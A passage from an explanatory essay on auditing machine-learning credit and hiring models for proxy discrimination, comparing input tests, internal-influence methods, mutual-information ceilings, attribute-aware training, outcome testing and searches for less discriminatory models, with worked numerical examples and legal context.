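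The lender must also choose how wide to make the ranges. Narrow ranges reveal small pockets of group members but also flag more inputs by chance, and a range with only one person in it always consists entirely of one group. The choice of B can also change the result. In data on Californians' incomes, Sharma set B at 3, and the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race". The group made up about 12 per cent of the records but at least 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28 per cent. With B at 19, the threshold would have been about 72 per cent, and education would have passed.

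Sharma then applied the correction described earlier to the inputs that failed. In the artificial data, all of them then passed, and those that predicted the outcome well kept 68 to 90 per cent of the AUC they had added to the model. In the income data, education kept between 51 and 89 per cent of the AUC it had added, at three settings of one version of the correction.

Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded this research and has a commercial interest in the methods, some of which have patents pending. The experiments used artificial and public data, so they are easier for others to check, but they did not include a real lender's model.

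US lenders often have to estimate race, which makes real proxies look weaker. Suppose the estimate gives every member of a group a 90 per cent chance of membership and everyone else a 10 per cent chance. If 95 per cent of the people in some range of an input's values belong to the group, the estimate will put the share at 86 per cent. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This fails when the errors in the estimates depend on the input being tested, as they do if a lender tests postcode with estimates based on where people live.

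A larger gap, which Sharma acknowledges, is that the test examines one input at a time. In the imaginary town, neither district nor housing tenure alone changes the odds of minority status, but together they identify 80 per cent of people correctly. In the lending example, all 100 weak clues would pass because each multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

An auditor can find such combinations by measuring how well the whole set of inputs predicts the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues add that the model used for this prediction should be the same type as the one in use, so that it can detect the same kinds of pattern. The auditor doesn't need to look inside either model. But when there are many inputs, being able to predict the attribute is a weak basis for a ban. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* notes that, given enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected attribute,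 so forbidding every set of inputs that predicts one would rule out most machine-learned models.

There are so many possible combinations of inputs that some will appear to identify a group by chance. An auditor who searches for the one responsible therefore has to confirm any discovery on new records.

### Following a proxy through the model

To test reliance, Anupam Datta and colleagues, who wrote *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, break a model into its individual calculations. Their software takes each calculation and measures two things:

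- **Association** is how closely the calculation's result matches the protected attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Influence** is how often the final decision changes when the software replaces one person's result with that of someone chosen at random.

The software reports a proxy if both exceed limits chosen by the auditor. It measures association in both directions, so the result and the attribute must each predict the other. For example, if a bank uses postcodes only to separate suburbs from the city centre, and both areas have the same racial mix, the software will not flag that calculation, even though the full postcode could reveal race.

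Looking inside the model can expose discrimination that comparing outcomes would miss. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that approves people from white neighbourhoods if they are keen to borrow, and people from Black neighbourhoods if they are not. If half of each group is keen, both groups have a 50 per cent approval rate. But the bank refuses the Black applicants who want a loan, and those it approves are unlikely to accept. The software would find the calculation that separates the neighbourhoods and show that it affects the decision.

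A person then has to judge whether each proxy is acceptable. A decision tree trained on a small set of Japanese credit records, without gender, split first on whether the applicant was unemployed. Unemployment was somewhat associated with gender, but Datta and colleagues think a lender could justify using it to assess credit.

If the proxy is unacceptable, the software replaces either the proxy or a nearby calculation with a constant, choosing the change that reduces accuracy least. In a decision tree built from the Adult records without gender, the software flagged the first question, which was about relationship status. It repaired the tree by removing a later question about education. This reduced the influence of relationship status and weakened the whole tree's association with gender, but left the first question in place. A lender might reasonably prefer to remove that question, which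 identifies husbands, and keep the one about education.

The method requires full access to the model and works on decision trees, random forests and linear formulas. It can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues also say that a deep neural network expressed in this form would be a prohibitively large program. The closest equivalent for a language model is the edit by Karvonen and Marks, which also requires access to the model's internal calculations.

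An auditor with less access can change an input and see whether the decision changes. Weerts and colleagues note that the auditor only needs to be able to send cases to the model and receive its answers. This test could reveal, for instance, that a hiring model marks down résumés containing the word "women's". It is much harder to do with photographs, because the auditor would need pictures of people who differed in skin colour but were otherwise identical. Maps of the pixels that most affect a decision do not solve this problem, since a model that relies on the pixels in a face might be responding to its shape rather than its colour.

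*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic to examine one decision at a time. The method finds a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other characteristics. It treats that set as a sign of proxy discrimination if, in practice, the facts can all be true only of people in one group.

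In one example from German credit records, a man received a good credit rating because of five facts, including that he was single and wanted a car loan. No woman in the records was both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation applied only to men even though it didn't mention sex. A review of individual inputs would probably have missed this combination.

The example also shows that the method is sensitive to gaps in the data. Single women do borrow money to buy cars, so the rule holds only because none appear in these records. One such woman would have broken the rule, even if the combination still identified men almost perfectly. The method also has to establish that no change in the other inputs would alter the decision, which is manageable for the ten yes-or-no inputs in the demonstration but much harder for a large neural network.

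### Limiting what decisions reveal

Swisher avoids examining the model's inputs or calculations and proposes a limit on the mutual information between its decisions and a protected attribute. If X is race and Y is the decision, this is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers every combination of race and decision. Each term compares how often the combination occurs with how often it would occur if race and decision were unrelated.

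In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. White applicants with a recommendation make up 40 per cent of the total, as do Black applicants without one. The other two groups make up 10 per cent each. Each of the four groups would make up 25 per cent if race and recommendations were unrelated. The formula for mutual information gives 0.278 bits, where 0 means that race cannot be inferred from the recommendation at all and 1 means that it can be inferred with certainty.

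Swisher suggests 0.1 bits as a possible ceiling. A company whose model exceeded it would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less discriminatory design would achieve its aim. A rejected applicant would not have to identify which input was responsible.

But a lender that used only income could exceed the ceiling if incomes differed enough between groups. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, examined nearly all US mortgage applications and found large racial and ethnic gaps in approval and pricing. The gaps shrank after adjustment for borrowers' creditworthiness but remained economically meaningful. Applying the ceiling to the raw gap would mean treating all of it as suspect, including the part linked to creditworthiness. Leaving that part out would mean assuming that lenders measure creditworthiness fairly.

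Swisher treats a breach as a presumption the company can rebut, which partly answers this objection. But a compelling interest is a much higher standard than the legitimate business need a lender must show in an ordinary disparate-impact case.

The suggested ceiling also permits very large disparities. The table applies the formula to equal numbers of white and Black applicants.

| White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Mutual information |
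|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| 68% | 32% | 0.096 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.029 bits |
| 10% | 0% | 0.052 bits |

The gap in every row breaches the four-fifths rule used in US employment, but only the top row exceeds 0.1 bits. An employer could recommend one in ten white applicants and no Black applicants without reaching the 0.1-bit ceiling. The measure stays low when an employer rejects nearly everyone, because a rejection then gives little information about the applicant's race. A much lower ceiling would catch this case, but it would also catch more lenders whose decisions differ by race only because their applicants' finances do.

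The imaginary bank would also pass this test, even though it approves keen borrowers from white neighbourhoods and reluctant ones from Black neighbourhoods. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves half of each group, so the mutual information between its decisions and race is zero.

### Training with the attribute and then fixing it

In Pope and Sydnor's method, the lender includes the protected attribute during training so that the model can estimate the attribute's effect separately from those of the other inputs. When making decisions, the lender gives everyone the same value for the attribute, such as the average.

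In Žliobaitė's invented society, a regression that left out immigrant status valued each year of education at 128 instead of 100. Including immigrant status gives the correct rule, with the 500 lost to prejudice as a separate term:

salary = 1,000 + 100 × years of education − 500 × immigrant

Half of the people in the records are immigrants, so the lender or employer replaces the last variable with 0.5 for everyone:

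salary = 750 + 100 × years of education

Education's weight now has its true value, and average pay stays the same. The method removes the part of that weight that stood in for immigrant status, but immigrants still receive 260 less on average because they have less education.

It can also neutralise combinations of inputs, an advantage over the input accountability test. In the lending example with 100 clues, an aware model would not use the clues. Averaging its predictions of 10 and 20 per cent gives 15 per cent for everyone with the same financial record, whereas a blind model would have given some of them more than 19 per cent.

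These calculations assume that training correctly separates the attribute's effect from everything correlated with it. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested that assumption on US mortgage data and German credit data using lasso regression, which drops variables that add little to the prediction. The models varied in whether they kept race or sex and how much weight they gave it. After Gillis assigned everyone the same race or sex, these differences led to meaningfully different predictions and disparities.

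Suppose a score built from shopping data matches race for 98 per cent of borrowers. Race and the score are almost equally useful for predicting default, so small differences in the training records can determine which one lasso keeps. Giving everyone the same race removes race's effect on the predictions if lasso kept race, but changes nothing if it kept the score. The two models would be about equally accurate, so the lender would have little reason to suspect that only one was free of the proxy.

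Ridge regression can fail differently because it tends to divide the weight between closely correlated variables, as in Tschantz's example of two identical inputs. Holding race fixed would then remove only about half of its effect from the score.

*Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), an earlier summary of this work, adds the conceptual objection that the weight a prediction algorithm puts on race should not be read as a measurement of race's effect on default. The algorithm searches for any combination of weights that predicts well, and many combinations may do so.

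This is strong evidence against applying Pope and Sydnor's method to lasso without further checks. It is weaker evidence against the basic idea behind the method, because a lender could stop the algorithm from dropping race or use a method designed to estimate race's effect. Even then, the estimate would be least reliable when the other inputs predicted race almost perfectly, which is when the correction matters most.

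An auditor can use this method without interpreting the finished model but must control its training, so a company that buys a finished model cannot use it. The lender also needs data on the protected attribute during training, which may raise the legal difficulties described earlier.

### When including the attribute narrows the gap

Outcome testing examines the effects of a model's decisions, rather than trying to remove a protected attribute's influence. An auditor runs the model on people whose race is known, without giving it their race, and compares its predictions across racial groups. This is easier to do with a model than with a loan officer, because the auditor can run thousands of cases before the model affects any customer.

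With a language model, the result also depends on the prompt. Swisher recommends testing a sample of the prompts the system is likely to receive. Karvonen and Marks found that ordinary details about an employer created large gaps, which supports that advice.

Outcome testing works on a model that nobody can read, but it cannot identify the cause of a gap. It can also support giving the model the protected attribute, which input review rules out. Gillis simulates a lender that cannot observe borrowers' ability, which affects default, and uses college attendance as a proxy. Average ability is the same in every group, but discrimination in admissions keeps some able minority applicants out of college. Not having attended is therefore weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower.

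The numbers below illustrate the same idea with equal numbers of white and minority borrowers. Half of each group has high ability and a 5 per cent default rate, while the other half has a 15 per cent default rate. Among white borrowers, 80 per cent of those with high ability and 20 per cent of the others attended college. The figures for minority borrowers are 40 and 10 per cent.

| Predicted default rate | Blind model | Aware model | Race used in training, then averaged out |
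|---|---|---|---|
| Attended college, either group | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Did not attend, white | 11.8% | 13% | 12% |
| Did not attend, minority | 11.8% | 11% | 12% |
| Average, white | 9.4% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Average, minority | 10.6% | 10% | 10.75% |

Both groups default at 10 per cent, but the blind model rates minority borrowers as riskier. It gives everyone who did not attend college the same prediction, which is too high for minority borrowers and too low for white borrowers. The aware model corrects both errors and rates the two groups as equally risky.

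The last column shows that stopping a model from using race can conflict with treating groups equally. Averaging out race ensures that it has no effect on anyone's prediction once college attendance is known. But averaging also discards the information that would have corrected the unfair measurement, so the gap becomes slightly wider than in the blind model.

A blind model can also apply the majority's pattern to everyone, as in the earlier example of men's and women's work experience. Gillis suggests that this could happen with a borrower's number of children, if that number predicted default only among white borrowers.

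Including the attribute will not always help. Gillis expects that it usually won't narrow the gap if the attribute has a direct relationship with the outcome. The lending audit by Coots and colleagues found that including the attribute would have increased approvals for women but reduced them for Black applicants. A lender or regulator would have to compare models with and without the attribute to know whether including it helps, even where the law did not allow the lender to use the model that included it.

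### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A gap between groups is harder to defend if the company could have reduced it without losing much accuracy. Developers can check this by training several models with different inputs or settings and comparing their accuracy and gaps. They can also train a model to limit the gap, or adjust its scores afterwards. These methods don't require anyone to understand how a model works, but they do require the training data and enough access to build alternatives.

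In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan proposes ranking alternative models by total proxy power, a measure of how strongly a model depends on stand-ins for protected attributes. Under this test, if two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the company should use the one with less proxy power.

To show how to find proxies, Fagan describes a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, which together explain all the differences in borrowers' risk. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power, because they had been useful only for revealing who was divorced. This is the omitted-variable check described earlier. The bank does not have to keep marital status in the final model.

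In Fagan's example, the statistician then replaces the two proxies with military service, which is unrelated to marital status, and the model still explains all the differences in risk. This is impossible, because if marital status completely explains those differences, a fact unrelated to it cannot explain any of them. A replacement that predicted equally well would have to measure whatever connects divorce with default, perhaps a loss of household income, and would probably correlate with marital status too.

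The error does not undermine Fagan's general rule that a company should remove proxies if doing so does not reduce accuracy, but it makes such cases look easier to find than they are. If the protected attribute itself helps to predict the outcome, removing every trace of it will make the predictions worse. A company is more likely to be able to remove proxies without losing accuracy if the old model used the attribute to estimate something the company could have measured directly, like height in the earlier hiring example.

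For cases where making a model fairer reduces its accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power. Small losses of accuracy probably reflect differences in measurement technique, and a simple cap would save courts from having to consider each one. When the loss is larger, lenders can use an argument Sharma reports, that a company need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet its business objective, and companies have some freedom to define that objective.

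Comparing models by their outcomes can also favour a different model from comparing them by proxy power. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, more flexible models widened the gap in interest rates mainly by fitting default more closely, not by inferring race. Someone looking for the smallest gap might therefore reject a flexible model that barely relied on race and choose a cruder one that relied on it more. Fagan's measure would be more useful for comparing how much models rely on race, but it requires someone to separate proxies from other inputs, which is difficult in an opaque model.

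A model that looks fair in a search may be less fair on new data. The bias in Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model reversed direction on real applications, and medical image models that were fairest in Boston were often less fair at other hospitals. When a developer tries many models and selects the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance, so the chosen model needs another test on records not used in the search.

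The company has the data and the model but little incentive to look for an alternative that could be used against it. Fagan thinks plaintiffs are in the best position to keep companies honest, provided they can get data for testing.

That condition may be hard to meet. In May 2026 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* refused to give the plaintiffs the company's bias-testing data, according to Swisher. It accepted Workday's account that lawyers had selected the data and that the testing was part of their legal advice, though it said the underlying data might still be available. Law firms have since advised other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests. Swisher would instead require developers to give a regulator their training data, list of inputs, model design and test results before anyone uses the system to make important decisions.
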